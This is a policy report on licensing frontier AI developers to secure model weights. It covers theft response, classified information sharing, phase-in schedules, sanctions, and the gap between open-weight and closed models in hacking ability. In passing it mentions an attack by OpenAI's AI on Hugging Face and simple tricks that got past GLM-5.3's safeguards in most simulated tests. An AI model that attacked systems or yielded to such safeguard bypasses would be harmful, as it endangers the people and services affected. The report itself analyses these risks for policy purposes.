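The agency's most urgent task is to make sure the theft has stopped. It may have to order the developer to disconnect the affected machines, even if that interrupts the service. The developer should preserve its logs, replace passwords and keys, and check whether the intruder altered any models or gained access to others. It should also assume the intruder left a way back in.

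A developer can effectively reverse a theft only if the thief copied an encrypted file without the key. The developer can then encrypt its own copies with a new key and destroy the old key, which leaves the stolen file useless unless the thief can break the encryption.

The emergency powers in current bills apply to the developer, so they could not switch off a copy held by a thief with readable weights. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders restrict the developer's use of its model. The July 2026 bill described in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. After a theft, withdrawing the developer's own version would mostly harm honest customers, unless the developer's systems were still exposed.

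The developer's copy is useful for defense because it can do whatever the stolen one can. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer and the government can run it on important software and fix the flaws it finds before the thief exploits them. If it can help design pathogens, the agency can warn the companies that make DNA to order and ask them to check customers more strictly. Both measures require telling people outside the company about the theft, so the agency can't keep it entirely secret.

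The government can also look for the stolen copy. A thief without a data center has to rent computing power, and cloud companies could watch for an unfamiliar customer running a very large model. Developers can train a model to give a distinctive answer to a secret prompt, which would help identify a stolen copy that someone is selling access to. A careful thief might train that answer away, and neither method would find a copy running inside a foreign government's own data center. Sanctions and prosecutions may still deter future thefts.

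The developer should normally keep protecting the stolen model, because a copy held by one intelligence service is much less dangerous than one anyone can download. If the thief publishes the file, there is little left to protect, and the agency can lift the security requirement for that model. The agency should raise the requirement for the developer's next model if the theft showed that attackers were more capable than it had assumed when setting the license terms.

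## Classified and controlled information between agency and licensee

A licensing agency and a developer each hold secrets that the other needs. The agency may know that a foreign intelligence service has found a way into a certain brand of server, or that a developer's new model has crossed a danger threshold on a secret test. It may have a restricted annex that describes the attacker every licensee must stop. The developer sends the agency its network designs, known weaknesses, audit findings and incident reports, which together would help a thief plan a break-in.

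Sharing information is difficult in both directions. The agency's warnings often come from spies or intercepted messages, so the government wants few people to read them, but the engineers who have to act on a warning need to understand it. When the developer shares its files, it needs to be sure that the agency won't leak them or have to release them to a competitor under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

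### Five categories of protected information

US law already has several categories for sensitive information, and each has its own rules about who may read it.

| Category | What it covers | Who may read it | Use in an AI license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information | Government information whose release could damage national security, graded Confidential, Secret or Top Secret | People with a clearance at that grade, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know | Threat intelligence and secret test results |
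| Restricted Data | Nuclear weapon design, and the production of bomb material or its use for energy, unless declassified | People with a suitable clearance and a need to know | Tests of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon |
| Safeguards Information | Detailed security plans of nuclear licensees | People with a need to know who have passed a fingerprint and background check | None yet, but a good model |
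| Controlled unclassified information | Unclassified government information that law or policy protects | Anyone with a lawful government purpose | The agency's copies of a developer's files |
| Protected critical-infrastructure information | Security information that companies give CISA voluntarily | Trained officials and contractors with a need to know | Voluntary warnings |

The government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a developer's own network diagram doesn't become classified just because it would help a spy. The agency could classify its report on that network, but then most of the developer's engineers couldn't read about the faults they had to fix.

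The government can generally classify only information it controls, but Restricted Data is an exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a private physicist's new idea for a nuclear bomb is secret from the moment it exists, which lawyers call "born secret". A model's answer to a question about nuclear bomb design might also be born secret, so the agency would need separate arrangements for testing models on nuclear weapons questions.

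Safeguards Information is the category that best fits a license. Congress created it in 1980 for details such as alarm layouts and guard plans at nuclear plants, and its rules apply to the company's copies as well as the government's. Employees need a background check but not a clearance, so a plant can let its alarm technicians read about an alarm's faults. Congress would have to create an equivalent category for AI, because this one covers only nuclear licensees.

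The remaining categories give a licensee less protection than their names imply. The rules on controlled unclassified information cover the agency's copy of a developer's file but not the developer's original, and the label alone doesn't let the agency refuse a FOIA request. The law on critical-infrastructure information blocks such requests and limits how regulators can use what companies submit. But it excludes anything a company submits as the basis for a licensing decision, which would be most of what an AI developer had to file. A licensing statute should therefore contain its own FOIA exemption.

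### Protection that can expire

Congress let the federal security program for chemical plants lapse in July 2023. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could no longer inspect high-risk plants or make them follow their security plans. The law that authorized the program had also created a secrecy category for the plants' vulnerability assessments, so the lapse put the legal basis for protecting those assessments in doubt. CISA still had the assessments when hackers broke into its system in January 2024.

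Much of the current information sharing between companies and the government depends on another temporary law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from some lawsuits and public-records requests when they share signs of an attack. The act lapsed for six weeks in fall 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026).

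The latest extension of the cyber threat-sharing law runs only until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). That dispute could stop companies from sharing warnings, even though it is not about whether they should share them.

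The 2015 law does at least continue to protect information that companies shared before a lapse. A licensing statute should do the same. Congress may want the agency's powers to expire unless renewed, but a developer can't then take back the list of weaknesses it gave the agency.

### The secret benchmark and the unpublished framework

As part of the Trump administration's voluntary system for reviewing AI models, Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified process to measure their cyber abilities (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a developer can therefore learn whether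 its model is covered only by approaching the government.

The order doesn't classify the framework for how developers and the government work together. Officials finished the framework by the August deadline but didn't publish it. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," a White House official said, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

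Sources who were briefed on the framework described some of its contents to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. During the government's review of up to 30 days, a developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who used it. These security requirements resemble those of a license, and companies that weren't invited to the White House briefing can't read them. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies that attended had agreed to the arrangement.

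The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In its letter of October 30, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The framework is seven pages long, and another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government cited national security, among other grounds, for withholding the framework. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, though the document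 may contain some classified passages, or officials may have classified it later. The government also claims that no part of any record can be released separately. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Developers could train their models on published test questions, and spies could use published scores to identify the model most worth stealing. These reasons don't apply to rules about storage and access logs. RAND published a far more detailed list of protections in 2024.

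### Complying with a rule that few employees may read

Suppose the agency warns in a restricted annex that a foreign intelligence service has been breaking in through a remote-management chip in one brand of server. Only three people at the developer have clearances, and they can tell the engineers to disable the chip but can't explain why. The engineers might then leave it running on the backup machines, because they don't know what kind of attack they're trying to stop. A sudden order to disable one brand's chips would also reveal much of the secret.

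The agency could reduce this problem by writing a classified and an unclassified version of each warning. The classified version would explain how the government learned of the threat. The unclassified version would tell engineers what to do, when to do it by, and what they need to know about the attack to do it properly. Intelligence agencies already write some reports with a "tear line", below which the text is safe to share more widely. Every binding requirement should appear in an unclassified version. Otherwise the agency could punish a company for breaking a rule that the people responsible for following it had never seen.

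Some classified material would remain, and a developer would need cleared specialists in networks, chips and personnel security to use it. If a developer needs 12 such people, loses three a year and waits 227 days for each replacement's Top Secret clearance, about two positions will be vacant at any time. Clearances are normally limited to US citizens, and many of the best candidates may not be citizens. The developer also needs a facility clearance and an approved room before it can keep classified documents.

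A one-day read-in avoids the wait for a clearance. The government gives someone without a clearance access to particular secrets for a single briefing, after they sign a nondisclosure agreement. Federal agencies used read-ins in 2018 to warn state election officials about foreign threats. They would suit an urgent warning to a developer's chief executive, who could order a server disconnected that afternoon. But engineers designing a network need to consult a standard for months, and they will forget or misremember the details if they heard it once and couldn't keep notes.

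### Challenging a secret standard

A developer that fails a classified test may think the test was wrong. For example, the testers may have given the model tools that no thief would have, or mistaken an old server for one that holds weights. The developer can't argue this without knowing what the testers did.

The executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a licensing statute would need an appeal process. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, list the safeguards that courts expect when a license restricts speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A court might not require all of these for a security condition, because rules about guarding a file don't depend on what anyone says. But a developer with billions of dollars at stake should have them anyway, and it would not have clear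 standards if the standards were wholly secret.

Mark and Scher also note that rules on military or foreign affairs can skip the usual period of public comment. The agency could use this exception to update its restricted annex quickly. If it also used the exception for the main rule, nobody outside government could point out a mistake before the rule took effect.

A 2014 case suggests the minimum a court would require of the agency. President Obama had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that the company should have been able to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it, but had no right to the classified evidence. An AI developer could probably expect the same, though this would be of little use if the decisive evidence were a classified test.

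A judge can read classified evidence in private, but then hears only the government's account of it. The statute could let a cleared lawyer and a cleared technical expert read the evidence on the developer's behalf. They couldn't reveal it to the developer, so they couldn't ask its engineers whether a claim was true. The expert should therefore be someone who has already studied the developer's systems. Each developer could choose an expert when it applied for its license, long before any dispute.

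### One agency with every developer's weaknesses

Keeping most inspection details at the developer's premises reduces what a thief could take from the agency. But the agency would still hold incident reports, repair deadlines, its restricted annex and the names of the people who control the weights.

Federal agencies have a poor record of protecting such information. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. These files described applicants' debts, relatives and foreign contacts, which a spy would want to know about an engineer with access to weights. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of the Commerce Secretary, whose department would house the AI regulator under several current bills.

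Suppose each of 12 developers has a 5% chance a year of losing its own file of weaknesses to thieves. On average, thieves would get 0.6 files a year, and they would almost never get all 12. If the agency also kept a copy of every file and had the same 5% chance of a breach, the average would double to about 1.2 files a year. The chance of losing all 12 at once would be at least 5% a year, or about 40% over a decade.

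The agency could make it less likely that one breach exposes several developers by encrypting each developer's file with a different key and giving different staff access to each one. A stolen login would then expose only one company's file. Moving the most sensitive files to a classified network would keep out many hackers, but it wouldn't stop insiders. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, leaked Top Secret documents in Discord chat rooms.

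The agency should also face the kind of test it imposes on developers, with government hackers trying to steal a dummy file from its network every year. An inspector general could report the result to Congress. If the agency might have lost a developer's file, it should warn that developer within hours, because the developer urgently needs to fix every unrepaired weakness the file describes.

Taking copies of the weights would be much riskier for the agency than keeping reports. The executive order calls for protections against leaks and disloyal insiders when the government gets access to a model, but it doesn't require testing to be done on the developer's machines. A licensing statute should require that wherever possible. If a classified test has to run on government servers, those servers need the same protection as the developer's, and the agency should delete the weights afterwards.

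### Whether to classify AI research

Some people would go further and treat AI research itself like nuclear research. A researcher who discovered a much better way to train models could then be prosecuted for publishing it, even if the government hadn't funded the work. A security condition on a license is a separate proposal, because it doesn't have to restrict publication.

Supporters can cite an episode from 1940 that Mark and Scher recount. At the urging of the physicist Leo Szilard, scientists withheld measurements showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Withholding that one result may have set the German program back by years. But the scientists kept the secret voluntarily, and the German error was partly luck.

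Physical barriers also reinforced nuclear secrecy, because someone who learns how a bomb works still needs plutonium or enriched uranium to build one. Mark and Scher acknowledge that the barriers are lower for AI, which would make research secrecy harder to enforce.

The government would need a new law to do this. Existing rules on classification generally don't cover research that a company pays for and carries out itself, and the born-secret rule covers only nuclear subjects. The law would then have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects different parts of AI development to different degrees:

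- **Publications.** The protection for academic papers is well established. Commercial research might get somewhat less.
- **Algorithms.** The code used to train and run models is probably protected, since people write it, read it and discuss it. In the 1990s courts sided with the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program without a license, though the case never produced a binding precedent.
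- **Weights.** These probably aren't protected, because they are instructions to a machine. Nobody explains an idea to a colleague by reciting a trillion numbers.

Critics can answer that a language model's whole function is to produce language, so its working parts can't be separated from its expression. The Supreme Court has never settled whether software is speech. But even if weights had some protection as speech, a rule requiring secure storage would be much easier to defend than a ban on publishing a paper.

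Such a ban would be a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens, and courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a history of the Vietnam War even though it was classified. Mark and Scher explain that the government has to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

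The government has once won a court order blocking publication of born-secret information. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

AI research would be a harder case for the government. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated destruction comparable to the bomb's. The evidence of danger has grown since then. Semafor mentions, for example, an attack by OpenAI's AI on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. But a paper about training methods could lead to an attack only if someone built the model and misused it. A court could more easily accept a ban on publishing specific instructions a model had produced for making a weapon.

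Classification would also harm the research that makes AI safer. Outside scientists need to know how models work to find their flaws, and a method for making training more efficient may also help explain why a model deceives its users. If only people with clearances could discuss such methods, developers would lose most of their outside critics. A license that protects files but allows publication avoids this harm, but the government could not stop a developer from publishing something that should have been kept secret.

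### Outside research and public accountability

Secrecy has already begun to affect outside safety research. In June, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that the administration had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing unit in the Commerce Department, to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. The Wall Street Journal, as summarized by Gizmodo, reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave that instruction. Without published evaluations, other researchers can't check the government's methods or notice a danger that its testers overlooked.

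Publishing a detailed evaluation might teach criminals how to misuse a model, which is a good reason to leave out the prompts and hacking techniques that worked. That risk doesn't justify hiding which kinds of ability the testers measured or how confident they are in the results. An agency could publish its danger categories and scoring rules while keeping the test questions secret.

Secret rules also make favoritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical in which a president secretly gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the current arrangement suits industry insiders because big, well-connected companies can help write rules their smaller competitors can't see. Neither source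 shows that such abuse has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it under the current rules.

More than two dozen groups from both left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework, writing that the government had a "fundamental responsibility to share the parameters of the process", Semafor reported. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include the free-market R Street Institute and the consumer group Public Citizen.

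The public can't judge whether a secret test was fair, so some oversight has to happen in private. Congressional committees, the GAO and a few cleared outside researchers could read the classified material and publish their conclusions. The statute should require the researchers to rotate, as resident examiners do, and bar the agency from choosing all of them.

Much of the rest can be public without helping a thief. The NRC reports how many plants fail its mock attacks each year, and the GAO has published the number of overdue inspections at defense contractors. An AI agency could publish similar totals, the number of licenses it refused, and the general reason for each refusal. With only a dozen licensees, even a total can reveal too much, since readers may easily match "one developer failed" with a delayed product. The agency could hold back such a figure until the developer had repaired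 the weakness, but it should have to publish it within a year.

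## Timing, phase-in and sanctions when no developer meets the standard

Many proposals would have the government check a frontier model just before its release. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that the United States should vet its most powerful models before they reach the public, as it does cars and medicines. A check at that point can catch a model that misbehaves, but it comes too late for security because someone who steals the weights can use them months before the public can.

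### When to check

Suppose a training run ends on April 1 and the developer uses the model internally until releasing it on July 1. By the time an inspector arrives on the release date, the weights have been on servers for 91 days. A thief could already have copied them all, even if limits on outgoing data made the copying take 90 days.

Some models never reach a release check. In August, Anthropic disclosed a stronger model that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would make large developers explain how they decide whether to use a model internally but would leave the decision to them.

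A check before internal use is better, but it leaves the last weeks of training uncovered, when a checkpoint is almost as good as the finished model. The main check should therefore come before training starts. A proposal by the advocacy group ARI (2026) would similarly have the government examine each developer "from the outset", though it covers safety practices in general.

The drawback is that the agency must guess how capable the model will be. It could require tests at set points during the training run and make the developer pause if the model turned out to need more protection than planned. At release, the agency would only have to check the new places the developer was sending copies.

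All this takes staff, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that a required assessment is effective only if the government's testing unit can keep pace with every frontier release. Third Way puts that unit's budget at $15 million, too little to assess models systematically. If the agency is late with an assessment, the training run should wait, which would also give developers a reason to lobby for more agency funding.

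### A standard nobody meets

The leading developers are reportedly at or just below SL3, so a license that required SL4 today would stop all of them, while one that required SL3 would change little.

A halt, which some people would welcome, would bind only developers under American law, and Congress or the agency would be under enormous pressure to waive the rule within weeks. An SL3 license would do some good by preventing companies from lowering their own standards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in May 2025 the company removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 standard must stop. About a week later it released its first model under that standard. Anthropic reasoned that novices were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than by stealing it, and that few employees could steal it anyway. That may be right, but a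 company shouldn't be able to weaken a security standard just before it has to meet it.

Car emissions limits are a precedent for a standard that nobody can meet yet. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants by about 90% within roughly five years, without knowing how they would do it. The Environmental Protection Agency granted a one-year extension in 1973, after a court told it to reconsider its refusal, but it attached interim limits. As a result, most 1975 cars had catalytic converters. Congress postponed the final limits again, and carmakers met most of them only in the early 1980s. Cars still got much cleaner in the meantime because of the interim limits.

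A license would also change what companies can realistically promise. In its policy, Anthropic says it will delay development if necessary to match its competitors' safety, provided it has strong evidence that all those near the frontier can contain catastrophic risk. A license binding every American developer would supply part of that evidence.

### Dates and provisional licenses

If no developer meets the standard, the simplest solution is to phase in the requirements. A developer might have to meet SL3 immediately, install hardware limits on outgoing data within six months and reach SL4 within two years. The FRONTIER Act's July text would require large developers to comply within a year of enactment, or within 90 days of first qualifying as large if that came later. Ninety days is enough time to write a security framework, but not to build a secure site, which can take years.

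Anthropic sets its own security deadlines in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In May 2026 it moved the deadline for two ambitious security projects from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run models in isolated environments soon, though it had not focused on matching physical security. This is a fairly good record, with a delay of four and a half months. But Anthropic's view of what is feasible seems to have changed within five months, which suggests that an agency shouldn't treat a developer's view as final.

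The roadmap's next security target is July 1, 2027, when Anthropic aims to have made a "strong majority" of a list of improvements. But Anthropic also considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it recommends roughly SL4 security for models that can. Such a model could therefore arrive before the recommended security is in place. A license should tie each security milestone to both a date and a level of model ability, and require developers to meet it when the first of the two is reached.

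A provisional license lets the developer proceed while it works toward the standard, but that work can go unfinished for years. The Food and Drug Administration approves some drugs on early evidence if the maker promises further trials, and some makers have taken years to complete them. In 2022 Congress let the agency require that a trial be under way before it approves the drug. An AI agency could likewise grant a provisional license only after the developer had ordered the hardware and hired the staff it needed. The license should expire automatically, so that officials who might hesitate to revoke it have to justify any extension in public.

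### Plans of action and substitute protections

CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification program, lets a contractor with a few gaps work under a plan of action, but the contractor's conditional status expires if it doesn't close them within 180 days. It can't postpone the most important requirements. The deadline improves on the older rules, which had none, but it has had little testing because the Pentagon suspended the program's second phase.

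Compensating measures are temporary substitutes for required safeguards. A nuclear plant with a broken camera can post a guard in its place until someone repairs it. Mitch and colleagues describe how payment card companies and chemical plants could also use alternatives that achieved the same result. An AI developer still waiting for hardware limits on outgoing data could keep the weights in one building and ban remote access to them.

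Temporary substitutes for required safeguards easily become permanent. In 2008 the GAO reported that some nuclear reactor operators had relied for long periods on workers patrolling for fires instead of making repairs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 had a similar weakness. If the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately, it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until it could, but it set no deadline.

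A license should set an end date for every temporary substitute for a required protection, and have hired attackers test the substitute as hard as they would test the protection it replaces. It also helps if the substitute is inconvenient, because a developer whose engineers all have to work in one building will want the permanent solution quickly.

### Limits on capability

An agency could also let a developer train only models that its current security can protect. The NRC did something similar in 1985, when it allowed the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island to run at up to 5% of full power while officials argued about evacuation plans. The limit held until 1989, even though the plant had cost more than $5 billion, and Shoreham never went into commercial operation.

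A model's ability is harder to measure than a reactor's power. A fixed cap on training computation would allow more capable models as techniques improved, so it is better to test the model directly, as long as the tests still work. According to Axios, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of its unreleased model than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The agency should therefore set the limit well below the point where it thinks the danger begins, and lower it if the tests stop distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones.

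This limit is less likely than the other arrangements to turn into a waiver, because the developer gets the more valuable model only by improving its security. It is politically vulnerable, though, because a developer stuck below the limit will argue that the tests are too cautious, and it will probably have more experts than the agency.

### Government help

Developers can't do everything SL5 requires on their own. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, writes that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier system and defend it against a top-priority state operation. Nevo proposes that the Defense or Energy Department start with small secure sites that can run finished models but not train them from scratch. These sites could also take in a model found to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale centers would follow, at a cost of tens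 of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them much like the national laboratories.

IFP's *Special Compute Zones* proposes making federal help with energy and permits conditional on meeting security requirements. This would be a strong incentive for a company that needs electricity for its next data center.

Developers might get licenses based on promises of government help that never arrives. In the 1980s the federal government agreed to start collecting spent fuel from nuclear plants in 1998. It still hasn't, so the fuel has piled up at the plants, and taxpayers have paid more than $10 billion in damages. A developer should get no credit toward an AI license for a government site until the site is open and the developer has moved the weights there.

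### Sanctions

Mitch and colleagues outline a series of sanctions for a government-enforced regime. The table adds revocation and the emergency orders in the July text of the FRONTIER Act. PolicyRisk summarizes the Act's penalties.

| Sanction | When it applies | Example terms | Effect on weights that already exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective plan | A failed inspection | 90 days for moderate problems, 30 for critical ones, with monthly check-ins | Better protection, if the developer follows the plan |
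| Fine | The developer doesn't carry out the plan | From $100,000 to $10 million or more, plus perhaps $5 million a day | None directly |
| Suspension | Repeated or severe violations | No frontier training or deployment until the developer fixes the problem | None, though it stops new models |
| Revocation | The developer can't or won't comply | The license ends | None |
| Emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $10 million a day for a breach, and up to 10 years in prison if it is willful | The order can require specific protections |

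The agency could also publish the developer's failures, preferably after the developer has fixed them. Mitch and colleagues found that regulators in the industries they studied used penalties sparingly and mostly wanted companies to fix their problems. That is the right priority here, but 30 days is far too long if an intruder can already reach the weights. In that case, the developer should have to take the weights offline the same day and then carry out the plan.

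Mitch and colleagues suggest capping total fines at a share of revenue, such as 2%. For a developer with $30 billion a year in revenue, the cap would be $600 million. A critical violation fined $10 million at the start and $5 million a day would reach the cap after 118 days, and further delay would add nothing to the fine. The agency should suspend the license well before then.

### Duties that outlast the license

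A developer that loses its license still has the weights, and they may be less secure if the loss of revenue leads it to lay off its security team. The duty to protect weights should therefore apply to anyone who holds them, with or without a license.

Nuclear law already works this way. A closed reactor's license continues past its expiration date until the NRC ends it in writing, and the owner must keep the spent fuel safe in the meantime. Owners also set money aside for the cleanup while the plant is still earning revenue. An AI developer could put up a bond that would cover a few years of protecting its weights. The duty to protect them would end only when the agency confirmed that the developer had deleted the weights or transferred them to another licensee, or that the weights no longer needed protection.

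Weights that nobody uses are much easier to guard than weights that run a commercial service. The developer could keep one encrypted copy offline, store the key separately under the control of two people and delete every other copy. It would still have to search for forgotten copies, preserve its access logs and report any theft it discovered later. If the company went bankrupt, its creditors could sell the weights only to a buyer with a license for that grade of model.

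### One application under three rules

Suppose a developer that inspectors have confirmed meets SL3 applies to train a model for which the rule requires SL4. Training takes 4 months, and installing the missing protections takes 12. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 2% chance each month of stealing weights guarded at SL3, and no chance once the weights are guarded at SL4 or encrypted offline. These figures are invented, and SL4 would not reduce the chance to zero in practice.

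- **Strict rule.** The agency refuses. The developer reapplies in month 12, when its security is ready, and finishes training in month 16.
- **Phased rule.** The agency grants a provisional license to train, but not to use the model. The developer finishes in month 4 and keeps the weights encrypted offline until month 12. If its security isn't ready then, they stay there.
- **Capability-limited rule.** The developer may train until tests show that the model is about to need SL4, which happens in month 2. It can use and sell that weaker model while it improves its security. It resumes training in month 12 and finishes in month 14.

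The table also shows a looser phased rule that lets the developer use the full model internally as soon as training ends.

| Rule | Weaker model available | Full model available | Time at risk | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | No | Month 16 | None | 0% |
| Phased, training only | No | Month 12 | 4 months | 8% |
| Phased, with internal use | No | Month 4 | 12 months | 22% |
| Capability-limited | Month 2 | Month 14 | None, if the tests are right | 0%, if the tests are right |

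The 8% figure is too high because it counts early checkpoints that are hardly worth stealing. Even so, most of the danger under the looser rule comes from using the model, so a provisional license should cover only training.

The capability-limited rule lets the developer sell a weaker model after two months and delays the full model by only two months compared with the stricter phased rule. But if the tests are wrong and the weaker model already needs SL4, it will spend ten months under weak protection, with an 18% chance of theft. If the tests have a one in four chance of being wrong in this way, the overall chance of such a theft is about 5%.

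On these numbers, the agency should grant the capability-limited license and stop the run before month 2 to leave a margin for error. If the agency can no longer determine through testing which models need SL4, it should refuse the license.

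## What the protection costs and how much it buys

Delaying a model by a year to improve its security makes sense only if the delay keeps dangerous abilities from people who would otherwise get them. Open-weight models make this doubtful, because people who can download a similar model don't need to steal one. A June 2026 newsletter on Lawfare argued that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Anthropic's Mythos moot. Whether that is right depends first on how similar the open-weight models are to Mythos.

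### How far behind the free models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. On December 3, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

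Other general measures give similar results. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its own index since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete.

The gap between open-weight and closed models seems wider in hacking, which matters more to a licensing agency. Epoch AI combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, and most of them test whether a model can build exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. In October, the best open-weight model on the index, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

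The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models were catching up.

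These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. Raschka notes that the measurements also leave out closed models that nobody outside the company can use.

### What a theft adds to a download

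A thief inside a developer's network can take a model before its release. Suppose the developer uses a new model internally for three months before selling access to it, and that open-weight models match its general ability three months after release and its hacking ability six to seven months after release.

| When the thief copies the weights | Head start in general ability | Head start in hacking |
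|---|---|---|
| End of training | 6 months | 9 to 10 months |
| Release | 3 months | 6 to 7 months |
| Three months after release | None | 3 to 4 months |

A criminal group would gain all of this time, but a leading Chinese developer would gain less because it has unreleased models of its own. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could erase years of a country's technological lead. That is hard to reconcile with gaps this small, unless the stolen model greatly speeds up the thief's own research.

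A few months can still matter a lot in hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Five months after the announcement, the paper reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong hacking abilities, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. If criminals had stolen Mythos Preview in April, they could have searched the same software at the same time as the defenders.

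Fasano and colleagues were writing for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that restricted release works. Finding a flaw also doesn't fix it. But AISI also describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and defenders seem to need that time. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an exponential rise in vulnerabilities that will take a long time to level off.

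Running stolen weights takes computing power, but a hacker needs little of it. A 500-gigabyte copy fits in the memory of one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it tested. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model could build an attack that read files on the computer of anyone who opened a web page. Serving millions of users or automating AI research requires a data center, so a chip shortage would hold back a rival developer much more than a gang of hackers.

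### What each side has to assume

Protecting weights is pointless only if open-weight models stay close to the frontier and little harm can happen in the months before they catch up. The first condition held up well in 2026. AISI cautioned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would reproduce the recent jump in hacking ability, but GLM-5.3 reproduced much of it within weeks. The second condition looks false for hacking. It is an open question for biological weapons, because neither AISI's tests nor Epoch's cyber index measures how far open models trail the frontier in that area.

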